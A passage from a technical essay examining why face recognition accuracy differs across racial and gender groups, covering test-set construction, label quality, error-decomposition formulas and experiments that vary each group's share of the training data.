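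Suppose the rule was to take only impostor pairs above a fixed similarity. In the invented groups A and B from earlier, B's false match rate at the shared threshold of 3.72 was more than six times A's. If the test includes only impostor pairs that score above 3, the rates are 7.4% for A and 10.3% for B, a ratio of 1.4. Most of the gap disappears because the selection removes the ordinary pairs on which B was worse off. *MixFairFace* (2022) reports an effect in this direction on the real data. It found clear differences in impostor scores between races and concludes that the official pairs greatly underestimate the bias.

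The choice of pairs could also have the opposite effect and give under-represented groups an easier test. A network that has seen few Indian faces may rate two Indian strangers as similar when a better network would not. Later systems would then score well on the Indian pairs it chose, while the Caucasian pairs it chose might show people who really do look alike. This is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to compare RFW scores between groups as if the pairs were equally hard.

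Some researchers have replaced the pairs. *Score Normalization*, for example, used random pairs of the same ethnicity and gender. *How to Boost Face Recognition with StyleGAN?* (2022) introduces a test set, RB-WebFace, that keeps every impostor pair, so no network is needed to select them. Both approaches remove the selection problem, but neither makes the photographs equally good across groups.

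RFW's first results offer a rough check on whether the test set determines the order. Wang and colleagues tested eight systems, four of them commercial, and all eight scored higher on Indian faces than on African faces, by margins ranging from less than 1 point for Amazon to 8.6 points for Baidu. These systems surely learned from different data, so the constant order points to something about the faces, the photographs or the pairs. Asian faces came last or next to last on six systems, but they came second on Face++, and Baidu's system scored higher on them than on Caucasian faces (90.27% against 89.13%). Since the test photographs were the same, something about these two Chinese systems must have moved Asian faces up the order, and their training data is an obvious candidate.

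### A test with self-declared labels

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents a Brazilian test set that deals with the labelling problem differently, by using people's own declarations of race or colour. It uses public videos of 5,103 elected politicians, who had made these declarations when they registered as candidates. The categories are those of the Brazilian census: white, black, *parda*, yellow (people of East Asian descent) and indigenous. *Parda*, the largest category in the population, has no equivalent in RFW and refers to appearance and social perception rather than ancestry.

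The race labels come from candidates' official declarations, not from software guesses. Diano and colleagues point out that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what a candidate declares. Two people who look alike can also legitimately declare different races.

The test set also includes blurred, turned and badly compressed faces that other test sets exclude. The network searched for each face among 70,861 official portraits. It ranked the right person first for 99.97% of the easy frames, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.10% of the hard ones. At those rates, each extra percentage point of hard frames lowers a group's accuracy by about 0.8 points. A group with 10% hard frames would score about 4 points below one with 5%, even if the network recognised both groups equally well at each difficulty level.

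A frame counted as hard if the network gave it a low similarity to the politician's portrait. Difficulty therefore depends on how well a network recognises the person, which is what is being tested. If a network is worse at recognising one group, more of that group's frames are counted as hard, and comparing groups within the hard category hides part of the gap. RFW's difficult pairs have the same weakness.

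The network recognised all the groups about equally well on easy and medium frames. On hard frames, it was most accurate for white politicians, followed by black and *parda* politicians, and least accurate for yellow and indigenous politicians. When it also had to decide whether the person was in the database, it was most accurate for indigenous politicians. If indigenous politicians are as rare in the test as in the population (0.6%), the test includes only about thirty of them, so a few people could account for either result.

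### Can software grade the photographs?

One way to make groups comparable is to give each photograph an automatic quality score and compare only photographs with similar scores. This works only if the scores measure how hard a photograph is to match, and recent tests cast doubt on that. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that, in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, poor scores did not always predict matching failures. As matchers improve, they can correctly match photographs that older quality measures score poorly. These findings don't show that the scores are less reliable for some groups than for others, but there are separate reasons to suspect it.

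Wu and colleagues compared their own brightness measure with commercial software that checks photographs against passport rules. The software gave an unusual cluster of very low readings for African-Americans, but their own measure did not. They suspected that the software was counting dark hair as part of the face. A similar fault could have affected the MORPH quality check described earlier, in which fewer African-American photographs passed.

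Other quality scores come from face-matching networks. MagFace, which Wu and Bowyer used alongside another tool, is trained to give higher scores to photographs of faces it can recognise more easily. If the network is bad at recognising some group, it may give that group low quality scores too. A researcher who then compares only photographs with equal scores would remove part of the gap that the training data caused, and wrongly attribute that part to photograph quality.

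### Explaining a gap without removing it

Matching can also make the test photographs unrepresentative. After Bhatta and colleagues removed bald and bearded people and matched on hair, they had 684 of the original 35,276 photographs of Caucasian men left, or about 2%. Those men were clean-shaven and wore their hair much as the women did. Most men and women who will stand in front of a camera still differ in hairstyle and facial hair, so near-equal accuracy in that subset is weak evidence that a system will recognise them equally well.

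Matching can also close a gap by lowering accuracy for the group that is recognised better. Beards help a network tell men apart, so removing them reduces men's advantage on false matches without making women any easier to recognise.

Researchers therefore need to hold hair, lighting and pose constant when testing whether training share caused a gap, but they should leave real differences in place when they want to know who will be wrongly matched or turned away. Even for the first purpose, a gap that hair explains may still be related to training, because a network that had seen more women with their hair worn in different ways might learn to ignore it. Some researchers have tried balancing training sets by facial hair for a similar reason.

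Bhatta and colleagues acknowledged that a gap caused by hairstyles is harder to fix than one caused by unbalanced training data. They suggested asking people to pull their hair back for official photographs. This would help only where someone controls how the picture is taken, and it would put most of the burden on women.

Lighting is more practical to change, because the operator can adjust it without asking the person to do anything. Wu and colleagues proposed adjusting the light for each face until its brightness falls in the best range, much as commercial iris scanners control their own lighting. Based on their figures, this should reduce errors in every group. It would not equalise false matches across groups, because the gap between African-American and Caucasian men persisted in well-lit photographs.

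## How can a group with fewer examples be easier to recognise?

Even if every group's test photographs are equally good and correctly labelled, a group with fewer training examples can have a lower error rate. The number of examples affects only part of a system's error, and the remaining error can be so much smaller for that group that it makes up for the lack of data.

### Bias, variance and noise

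Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts. To see what they are, imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and then running all the networks on one photograph. Their answers will not always agree. The *variance* is how often they depart from their most common answer. That answer may itself differ from the best possible one, perhaps because the network is too simple for the task, and this difference is the *bias* (a statistical term that doesn't imply prejudice). Even the best possible answer is sometimes wrong, for example when a photograph is too blurred to distinguish two sisters. The error that remains is the *noise*. Averaged over group $a$, the parts add up to its expected error:

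$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

When an answer can only be right or wrong, variance can lower the error. This happens when the most common answer is not the best one, because a network that departs from it does better. Chen and colleagues give variance a minus sign in such cases.

More data mainly reduces variance. Networks trained on different samples of a hundred faces may often disagree, but with samples of a million faces they will learn nearly the same patterns. Noise stays the same, because extra training photographs don't sharpen a blurred test photograph. Only more information about each case, such as a higher-resolution image, can reduce noise.

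It is less clear whether more examples reduce bias. A straight line fitted to points on a curve stays straight however many points there are. But an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the usual training methods push even very flexible networks towards the majority. If so, the model's bias on a minority group could fall as that group's share of the data rises.

A small group will usually have higher variance than a large one, but lower noise can outweigh this. Chen and colleagues used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to train and test a system that predicted who would die in hospital. White patients made up 70.8% of the total, but the system was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. There were only about 880 Hispanic patients, but the differences among the five ethnic groups were larger than chance would easily produce. Death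 rates do not fully explain the differences either, since Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different error rates.

It is hard to measure how much of such a lead comes from lower noise. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias depend on the best possible answers, which are usually unknown.

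### A formula with a floor

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates the effect of a group's own data from the effect of all the data:

$$\text{error}_g = s_g\,n_g^{-p_g} + t_g\,n^{-q_g} + d_g$$

$n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$, and $n$ is the total number. The first term shrinks only with more examples from group $g$, while the second shrinks with more examples from any group. The floor $d_g$ is the error that remains however much data is added. $s_g$ and $t_g$ set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents set how fast those terms shrink. With an exponent of 0.5, four times as much data halves the term.

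Rolf and colleagues give an example in which a group needs very little data of its own. Two groups follow the same linear rule with $d$ shared weights, except that each group has its own offset, a single number added to the result. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise, the expected squared error for group $g$ is roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n_g}+\frac{d}{n}\right)$$

The model estimates its weights from all the data but a group's offset only from that group's examples. With 100 weights and 100,000 examples, 1,000 of them from the group, errors in estimating the weights and the offset each add just 0.1% to the noise. The group therefore loses almost no accuracy by having only 1% of the data.

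Under the full formula, the smaller group can also have the lower error. Suppose 100,000 examples come from two invented groups, with $s=t=1$ and both exponents equal to 0.5. Group A has an error floor of 3%, and group B has an error floor of 1%.

| Training set | Group | Own-data term | All-data term | Floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 A, 10,000 B | A | 0.33% | 0.32% | 3% | 3.65% |
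| 90,000 A, 10,000 B | B | 1.00% | 0.32% | 1% | 2.32% |
| 50,000 of each | A | 0.45% | 0.32% | 3% | 3.76% |
| 50,000 of each | B | 0.45% | 0.32% | 1% | 1.76% |

As in the simpler example at the start, group B is recognised more accurately even though it has only a tenth of the data, and balancing the training set widens the gap because B improves with more data. Here the gap grows from 1.33 to 2 percentage points.

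Both groups have an error of about 3.64% when B's share is about 1.9%, and A has the lower error when B's share is smaller than that. A developer could make the errors equal by replacing four-fifths of B's examples with more from A, but this would raise B's error by more than half and lower A's by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

B's higher accuracy is not a reason to collect less data from B. Rolf and colleagues worked out which training shares minimise error across everyone the system serves, assuming that all groups have the same exponents. These shares do not depend on the floors. If B makes up 10% of the people served in this example, its best training share is about 19%.

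### Learning from other groups

The all-data term allows for transfer between groups. Gong, Liu and Jain (2020), in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, suggest how this might work for faces. Some patterns help identify anyone, and others matter mainly within one demographic group. A network can learn the general patterns from any group's photographs, so a small group needs its own photographs only for the patterns specific to it. But if patterns specific to the majority dominate the training data, the network may rely on those instead.

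Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, studied transfer in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each group is a cloud of points with its own rule for sorting them into two classes, and one linear classifier is used for both groups. A group with 10% of the data was classified more accurately after joint training than after training on its own data alone, if the two rules were similar enough and the data set wasn't too small. The majority could also benefit, but only with a data set of intermediate size. The method comes from statistical physics and is not fully rigorous, though simulations agreed with its results.

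The benefit of other data can fade as a group's own data grow. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model that started from other data did better when there were few examples of the target task, but one trained only on the target task gradually caught up.

One way to express transfer is to count examples from other groups at a discount. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, did this for language models trained on text in many languages. Leaving out an adjustment for repeated text, a language's effective amount of data is

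$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{own}} + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the value of text in language $i$ relative to text in the language itself.

By the same arithmetic, transfer can remove most of a small group's disadvantage in face recognition, but it is unlikely to put that group ahead of the majority. Suppose group A has 90,000 photographs, group B has 10,000, and each photograph is half as useful for the other group as for its own. B then has the equivalent of 55,000 photographs and A has 95,000. If every photograph were equally useful for both groups, each would have the equivalent of 100,000.

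Training data from a large group could more easily put one small group ahead of another than ahead of the large group itself. Suppose A has 80,000 photographs, C has 15,000 and B has 5,000. If each of A's photographs helps the model recognise B as much as 0.5 of B's own would, but helps it recognise C only as much as 0.1 of C's own would, then B has the equivalent of 45,000 photographs in total and C has the equivalent of 23,000. B therefore has almost twice as much effective data as C, despite having a third as many photographs.

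This might explain why Indian faces scored higher than African faces in Kolla and Savadamuthu's test, if a network can apply more of what it learns from Caucasian faces to Indian faces than to African ones. But the advantage should shrink in a balanced training set. With 25,000 photographs from each of the three invented groups, B would have the equivalent of 37,500 and C 27,500. The Indian lead in their results did not shrink with balanced training. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because chance could easily have hidden some shrinkage. The next section covers experiments that change only the training shares, which measure transfer more directly.

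Group labels are not always a good guide to transfer. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) gives the example of a language model for Chinese, which benefits more from Japanese text than from Spanish. The three languages belong to different families, but written Japanese and Chinese share many words.

### Label errors, variety and repeated photographs

Wrong labels in the training data can cancel out a larger group's advantage. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) created artificial data for two groups, called male and female, and trained networks to sort cases into healthy and diseased. Women made up 80% of the examples. With few label errors, the networks were more accurate for women. When the researchers reversed 40% of the women's training labels, the women's lead shrank to 1.9 points. With equal numbers of men and women and the same label errors, the gap was about ten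 points wider and favoured men. Something similar could happen with photographs from the web if the names attached to one group's photographs are more reliable than those attached to another's.

A group can also be hard to recognise either because its error floor is high or because it has too few examples. More data helps only in the second case, and a single accuracy score can't distinguish the two. In the worked example, extra data hardly helps group A, because most of its error comes from its floor. Claucich and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA's celebrity photographs. With equal numbers of men and women, the networks were less accurate for men. Raising men's share to 80% narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45 points. Men's errors therefore seem to have come partly from a lack of examples, as they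 would if men had a large $s_g$.

The variety within a group matters too. In the model by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, a group with 10% of the data could have the higher accuracy if its points lay close together, because fewer examples are enough to describe a compact group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, found that a small neural network learned less well when a group's spread was either very small or large. Raising a group's share of the data helped if the group had the smallest spread, but made results worse, even for that group, if it had the largest. Their proof gives upper limits on the error, not the error itself. In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, by contrast, more data from a group can only lower that group's error.

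Faces are easier to match when they vary more between people and less between photographs of the same person, as with hair and beards. Gong and colleagues measured how far the network's outputs for each person's photographs spread around their average, and added a term to the training loss to make this spread more similar across groups.

Many nearly identical photographs improve recognition less than the same number of varied ones. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models, where dense, repetitive data brought smaller gains than the usual formulas predict. Neto and colleagues removed some of the people from a face dataset and found that some networks trained on the rest were at least as accurate as networks trained on the full set. A group with a small share but varied photographs may therefore have more useful data than its share suggests.

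### How well the formulas fit real data

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five data sets: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online courses, and US census data. None involved face matching or speech. The curves followed the general trends, but the individual values were often unreliable. When the task was to predict from census data who earned over $50,000 a year, the estimated floor was 16% for men and practically zero for women, but the women's estimate had a standard error of 5.2 points. The women's own-data term also had an exponent of only 0.018, so ten times as many women would shrink it by just 4%. A term that falls so slowly is effectively a floor, so the estimate of zero doesn't mean that more data could eliminate errors for women.

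The same problem affects attempts to plan data collection. Rolf and colleagues took ten random samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to decide how to divide the next 40,000 between two genres. On average, the resulting splits gave better results for the worse-served genre than an equal split did. But the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across the samples.

Some results contradict the formula, which implies that extra data from another group can never make performance worse. In the skin-lesion collection, removing one study's 7,401 images, all benign, from the 16,965 training images raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

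Longpre and colleagues allowed for differences between languages and had more success. Over 774 training runs, a formula that counted only a language's own text explained 70% of the variation in results held back for testing. Counting text in the other languages as well raised this to 98%. For new mixtures of languages, the figures were 64% and 82%. Languages with the same script tended to help each other more, and some pairs interfered with each other.

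In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to fit curves like those of Rolf and colleagues, but the curves were so unstable that they used straight lines instead. They varied groups' shares from 0% to 100% in the final stage of training on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was about the same whether or not that stage included any. Accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower when training included none of them. Neither a group's earlier share nor its earlier accuracy reliably predicted whether it would benefit from more data.

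A better predictor was how differently the network already represented the groups. Alloula and colleagues measured this with a distance $\varepsilon$ that runs from 0, when the representations of two groups are identical for each correct answer, to 1, when they don't overlap. They proved that if only the final layer changes, a change in training shares can alter a group's accuracy by at most

$$|\Delta\text{accuracy}_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta\text{accuracy}_{\text{overall}}|$$

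In their experiment with handwritten digits, $\varepsilon$ was 0.17 for digits above and below five. Even if overall accuracy stays the same, the formula allows a change of 34 percentage points, so it is too loose to predict much. The correlation they found between distance and sensitivity to training share is stronger evidence. A group that the network represents much like the others should have a small $s_g$ in the earlier formula, so a small share of the training data should reduce its accuracy only a little. All their tasks had only two possible answers, so the result may not apply to face matching.

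*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns more generally that the exponents of such curves are not necessarily universal properties of the data, and that even the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how researchers fit it.

### Why a floor is not a fixed property of a group

When a group with less training data scores higher, the task isn't necessarily easier for that group. Transfer, cleaner labels or easier test photographs could also raise its score, and a real difference in difficulty may disappear when the equipment or the task changes. Participants in a user study, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), nevertheless tended to see such a score as a justified result of task difficulty.

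The error that remains however much data there is, or the floor, depends partly on how the data was recorded. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that adding noise to hospital measurements raised this floor. Underexposed photographs would similarly raise the floor for dark-skinned people, and better lighting would lower it. Wrong labels in a test set, such as the misnamed photographs discussed earlier, also raise the measured floor.

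How difficult each group is to classify depends on the task, even when the people and measurements stay the same. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) shows this mathematically by changing how the correct answers depend on the inputs. In the census data, Chen and colleagues estimated the noise at 4–7% for women and 10–19% for men. Outside managerial jobs, 9% of women and 26% of men earned over $50,000, so a system that predicted a low income for everyone in those jobs would have those same error rates without having learned anything about either group. Across all jobs, the researchers' system missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, so high-earning women were harder to identify even though women were easier to classify overall.

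How easy a group is to predict also depends on the place and the information available. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) predicted incomes in all 50 US states, using different personal details and different ways of dividing people into two groups. For each combination, it compared how much each group's predictions could improve on a simple baseline. The ratio of one group's possible improvement to the other's ranged from 0.04 to 3.48.

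The gap in accuracy between groups can depend on when training stops. In image tests from *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), accuracy on the minority lagged at first and later caught up. When the minority was 1% of the data, catching up took 157% more training for one network and 280% more for another. Anyone who stopped earlier could have mistaken the delay for a higher minimum error rate on the minority.

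Gong and colleagues cite earlier research that called some groups inherently more prone to face-matching errors, because the differences persisted with algorithms that don't learn from data. Training share can't explain the differences in those algorithms, but the photographs and the designers' choice of which facial features to measure still could. Gong and colleagues also found that a network's design can affect the gap between groups. They trained two networks on the same balanced set, one standard and one with parts that adapt to each group. The standard deviation of accuracy across RFW's four groups was 1.11 points for the standard network and 0.60 for the adaptive one.

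## What happens when researchers change only the training shares?

The most direct way to measure the effect of training share is to train the same kind of network several times on different mixes of groups and test every version on the same photographs. Poor lighting, wrong names or unusually easy pairs in the test set can still affect which group is recognised most accurately. But these are the same for every version, so they can't explain why a group's score changes from one version to the next.

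Removing a group from the training set lowers accuracy on that group a lot, by 3 to 12 points in the clearest study. Halving the group lowers it by about one point. Once a group has a modest share, adding more people from it usually helps little, and equal shares have not produced equal accuracy. In one study, adding Asian people even lowered accuracy on Asian faces, probably because of how the researchers prepared the photographs.

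All the experiments on race below use BUPT-Balancedface for training and RFW for testing, so a fault in either dataset could affect every one of them.

### Leaving a whole group out

Kolla and Savadamuthu trained a network on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface, using 7,000 people from each group in the combination.

| Faces tested | Trained on all four groups | Trained on this group only | Trained on the other three |
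|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.85% | 89.83% | 83.05% |
| Asian | 94.37% | 89.23% | 85.60% |
| Caucasian | 96.97% | 92.38% | 92.08% |
| Indian | 95.48% | 88.40% | 92.05% |

When a group was left out of the training data, its score fell by 11.8 points for Africans, 8.8 for Asians, 4.9 for Caucasians and 3.4 for Indians, and each time the missing group scored lowest of the four. The training set also shrank by a quarter, but that can explain only a small part of the loss. The scores of the remaining groups changed much less, ranging from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.3.

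The last two columns compare training on 7,000 people from the group being tested with training on 21,000 people from the other groups. The networks recognised Indian faces more accurately after training on the other groups, and Caucasian faces about equally well either way. They recognised African and Asian faces more accurately after training on the same group. Kolla and Savadamuthu attribute the low African score partly to African faces resembling the other groups least, judging by the networks' similarity scores.

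These results also help explain why Indian faces can be recognised more accurately than African faces when Caucasians dominate the training data. A network trained only on Caucasians reached 84.3% on Indian faces and 74.5% on African faces. Adding 7,000 Caucasians to a set of 7,000 Indians cut the error on Indian faces by 39%, while adding them to a set of 7,000 Africans cut the error on African faces by 29%. So networks apply more of what they learn from Caucasian faces to Indian faces than to African ones, although the accuracy gap between Indian and African faces did not shrink after training on equal numbers.

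Training share also affected the threshold each group needed for a false match rate of 0.1%, an effect that accuracy on RFW does not show. Each network trained on a single group could use its most lenient threshold for that group, because it separated different people in that group better. When training included all four groups, the thresholds were similar. Equal training shares should therefore bring false match rates closer together when all groups share one threshold, even if accuracy stays unequal. If the researchers used RFW's standard pairs, each threshold depends on only about three impostor pairs, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single value.

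### White faces without White training data

Gong and colleagues trained their adaptive network on sets with progressively fewer White people, keeping 7,000 people from each other group. (They call RFW's four parts White, Black, East Asian and South Asian.) White faces were still recognised most accurately when the training set had 5,000, 3,500 or 1,000 White people. With no White people in the training set, White faces came second at 92.6%, behind South Asian faces at 93.4% and just ahead of East Asian and Black faces, both at 92.3%.

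This seems to contradict Kolla and Savadamuthu, who found that Caucasian faces were recognised least accurately after training without them. But the Caucasian scores were similar, at 92.1% in their study and 92.6% in Gong and colleagues'. The larger difference was in the other three groups, which scored 1.3 to 1.6 points lower in Gong and colleagues' experiment.

The final step of that experiment looks odd. Cutting the number of White people from 7,000 to 1,000 changed the other groups' scores by less than half a point, but removing the last 1,000, who made up under 5% of the set, lowered those scores by about 2 points. An unusually poor training run would explain this drop better than a sudden dependence on those 1,000 people.

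Accuracy was also only 0.3 to 0.4 points higher for White faces than for Black and East Asian faces, and the standard error of such a difference is about 0.5. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's test, accuracy was 1.5 points lower for Caucasian faces than for African faces, a difference of about three standard errors. The evidence better supports the conclusion that Caucasian faces lose their lead when the training set has no Caucasians, though the network still recognises them quite well.

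### Halving one group

Neto and colleagues tested a less extreme change than complete removal. They started with all 28,000 people in BUPT-Balancedface and randomly removed half of one group at a time.

| Group halved | Its accuracy before | Its accuracy after | Largest change in another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 93.38% | 91.92% | −0.60 |
| Asian | 94.22% | 92.95% | −0.24 |
| Caucasian | 96.67% | 95.60% | −0.42 |
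| Indian | 94.88% | 94.02% | −0.37 |

Halving a group lowered its accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 points, a modest loss that is probably not due to chance. Removing 1,000 people at random from the whole set raised African accuracy by 0.4 points. Having less data is unlikely to have caused that rise, so it gives a sense of how much scores vary by chance. The order of the groups changed only when Neto and colleagues halved the Asian group, whose accuracy then fell below that of the African group.

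For some groups, accuracy also depended on which people were kept in the training data. Accuracy on African faces was 92.8% with the 3,500 Africans whom a classifier had scored as most typical of their group, and 90.0% with the 3,500 least typical. For Indians the figures were 94.7% and 93.8%. The choice made practically no difference for Asians and Caucasians, so the African result is the main evidence for measuring group membership by degree.

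Neto and colleagues then tried to balance the set by typicality instead of headcount. One method repeatedly removed the least typical person from whichever group had the lowest average score. When it had cut the set to 24,500 people, accuracy on Asian faces was 94.2%, compared with 93.6% for a set of the same size with equal headcounts. But the method had not yet removed any Asians, so its set had 7,000 of them and the equal-headcount set had 6,125, a difference that could explain much of the gain.

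### Eighty-nine mixes of the same size

In the experiments described so far, removing people also made the training set smaller. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) avoided this by always using 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. They tried 89 mixes of the four groups. The table shows each group's accuracy as its share rises and the other three groups split the rest equally.

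| Group's own share | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 74.5% | 71.6% | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| 60% | 76.0% | 69.9% | 82.5% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 78.9% | 66.0% | 84.2% | 74.3% |

As a group's share of the training data grows, scores rise steadily for African faces, which is consistent with the added-data claim, and rise after a small dip for Caucasian faces. But scores fall for Asian faces and do not improve for Indian faces.

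This study's best-known comparison is between the equal mix and the mix with 30% Africans. Average accuracy was 74.8% with both, but the variance of the four group scores, which would be zero if all groups scored the same, fell from 13.5 with the equal mix to 8.2 with the other. Gwilliam and colleagues concluded that a slightly skewed training set can be fairer than a balanced one.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained their single-group networks five times each but mention no repeats for the mixes, so each mix's result seems to come from one run. The equal mix has 22 close neighbours, in which every group's share is between 23% and 30%, and their variances average 11.4. Among these 23 mixes, which hardly differ, the equal mix has the second-highest variance and the mix with 30% Africans has the lowest.

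Individual scores also varied from run to run. Twelve of those neighbouring mixes had the same number of Caucasians, give or take one person, yet accuracy on Caucasian faces ranged from 79.1% to 80.6%. The mix with 30% Africans happened to be near the bottom of that range, at 79.3%, which helped make its scores look more equal. The steady rise in the African column is better evidence than a comparison of any two mixes.

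### Why Asian faces did worse with Asian training data

Some of these results are hard to reconcile with Kolla and Savadamuthu's. A training set of half Africans and half Caucasians, with no Asians or Indians, gave higher accuracy than the equal mix on all four groups, including Asian faces (72.9% against 71.7%) and Indian faces (77.1% against 75.3%).

The conflict is clearer for the single-group networks, each trained on all 7,000 people from one group. Gwilliam and colleagues found that accuracy on Asian faces was 76.4% after training on Caucasians and 71.8% after training on Asians. Kolla and Savadamuthu got 77.7% and 89.2%, respectively.

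Chance can't explain this, because results varied little across the five runs and the same reversal appeared with all four training methods that Gwilliam and colleagues tried. A difference in data can't explain it either, because both teams used the same two collections. Both also trained 50-layer networks with ArcFace.

A more likely cause is how the photographs framed the faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped every picture to the face and aligned it so that the features fell in roughly the same places. Gwilliam and colleagues describe resizing the pictures but not cropping them. When they measured how much of each picture the face filled, they found that the African and Caucasian training photographs were similar to the test photographs, while the Asian and Indian ones had many more large faces. A network trained only on Asian faces would have learned mostly from close-ups but been tested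 on smaller faces.

If this is the cause, the lack of cropping should reduce accuracy most for the groups whose framing differs most. The scores fit that prediction. When a model was trained and tested on faces from the same single group, accuracy was lower in Gwilliam and colleagues' study than in Kolla and Savadamuthu's by about 3 points for Caucasians, 4 for Africans, 13 for Indians and 17 for Asians.

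This explanation is an inference from two separate papers. Training the same network with and without cropping would test it directly.

Gwilliam and colleagues rejected a version of this explanation. They argued that if balance were best and face size had distorted the results, the fairest mix would have been an even split between Africans and Caucasians, and it was not. But their argument assumes that equal amounts of useful data give equal scores, and Kolla and Savadamuthu did not find this with cropped photographs. Face size may also have inflated the benefit of adding Africans, because each added African replaced people from other groups, many of whose photographs were badly framed for the test.

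### Women's share of the training data

Experiments on women and men do not rely on BUPT-Balancedface or RFW. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 networks, using two training collections, three training methods and seven mixes of women and men. Five of the mixes had the same total size. The table gives results from the most accurate combination of collection and method, which used 22,499 people from MS1MV2. It shows the percentage of genuine pairs in MORPH that each network accepted at a false match rate of 0.001%.

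| Women's share | Caucasian women | Caucasian men | African-American women | African-American men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.94% | 99.50% | 97.88% | 99.81% |
| 25% | 96.51% | 99.21% | 98.58% | 99.78% |
| 50% | 97.45% | 99.24% | 98.44% | 99.72% |
| 75% | 97.57% | 98.59% | 98.85% | 99.43% |
| 100% | 97.71% | 90.91% | 98.35% | 94.79% |

Recognition accuracy for women rose most as their share of the training data grew from zero to a quarter, and rose little after that. Women were recognised more accurately than men only when the training set had no men. When it had equal numbers of women and men, Caucasian women still had more than three times as many missed matches as Caucasian men.

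The pattern was less consistent across all the networks. Albiero and colleagues made 24 comparisons, one for each combination of training collection, method and test set. Men scored highest after all-male training in 20 of them. Women scored highest after all-female training in only 6, though they scored lowest after all-male training in 18. Having no women in the training data hurt women's scores, but replacing the last men with women usually didn't help.

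Some of the irregularity comes from unstable training. One combination accepted only about 0.01% of genuine pairs in a set of celebrity photographs from the web. In another, removing men to balance the training set raised the score for African-American women from 70% to 85%, but the score for men also rose, so balance alone cannot explain such a large jump. With the most accurate combination, removing about 37,000 men to balance the full set slightly lowered women's scores on MORPH, so men's photographs had evidently been helping the network to recognise women.

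### Searching a database

Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues studied searches instead of one-to-one matching in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022). For each test photograph, the network searched all the others for the most similar one, and the result counted as correct if it showed the same person. They built training sets of 3,967 celebrities from CelebA, with about 18 photographs of each, and varied the share of the celebrities who were women.

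The results again show a steep rise followed by a plateau. One of the smaller networks recognised women with 88.7% accuracy when the training set contained no women, 92.4% when it was 10% women, 94.0% at 50% and 93.9% at 90%. Its accuracy on men was 96.1% after training on equal numbers of men and women. Even before any training, networks with random settings recognised men more accurately than women in a balanced test, so training share can't have caused that difference.

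A group's small share of the test data can also hide the effect of its small training share, because it makes searches for members of that group easier. If a database contains few women, there are fewer similar faces to confuse with a woman's photograph. Researchers often split one collection at random into training and test parts, so both parts have about the same share of women. When Cherepanova and colleagues did this with 10% women, accuracy on women was 95.1%, compared with 92.4% when the training share was the same but the test was balanced.

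### More people or more photographs of each person

Gwilliam and colleagues compared adding new people with adding more photographs of the same people. They started with 2,500 people from each group and 10 photographs per person. Then they added 12,500 photographs to one group, either five more of each existing person or ten of each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people raised accuracy more in all but one comparison.

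Cherepanova and colleagues also varied the number of photographs per person, with consistent results. Two of their training sets each had about 14,000 photographs of women, but one included 793 women and the other 3,967. The set with fewer women, which had about 18 photographs of each, gave better accuracy on women. A large network reached 88.6% with that set and 75.3% with the other.

Part of that difference comes from the common training practice of showing the network every person equally often. If a person has only three or four photographs, the network sees those same pictures repeatedly. Without this practice, the networks performed better when there were few photographs per person. Neither study shows that new people are unimportant in general. Adding five photographs per person may help a lot when each person has 10, but probably wouldn't when each has 100.

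### The same men with and without beards

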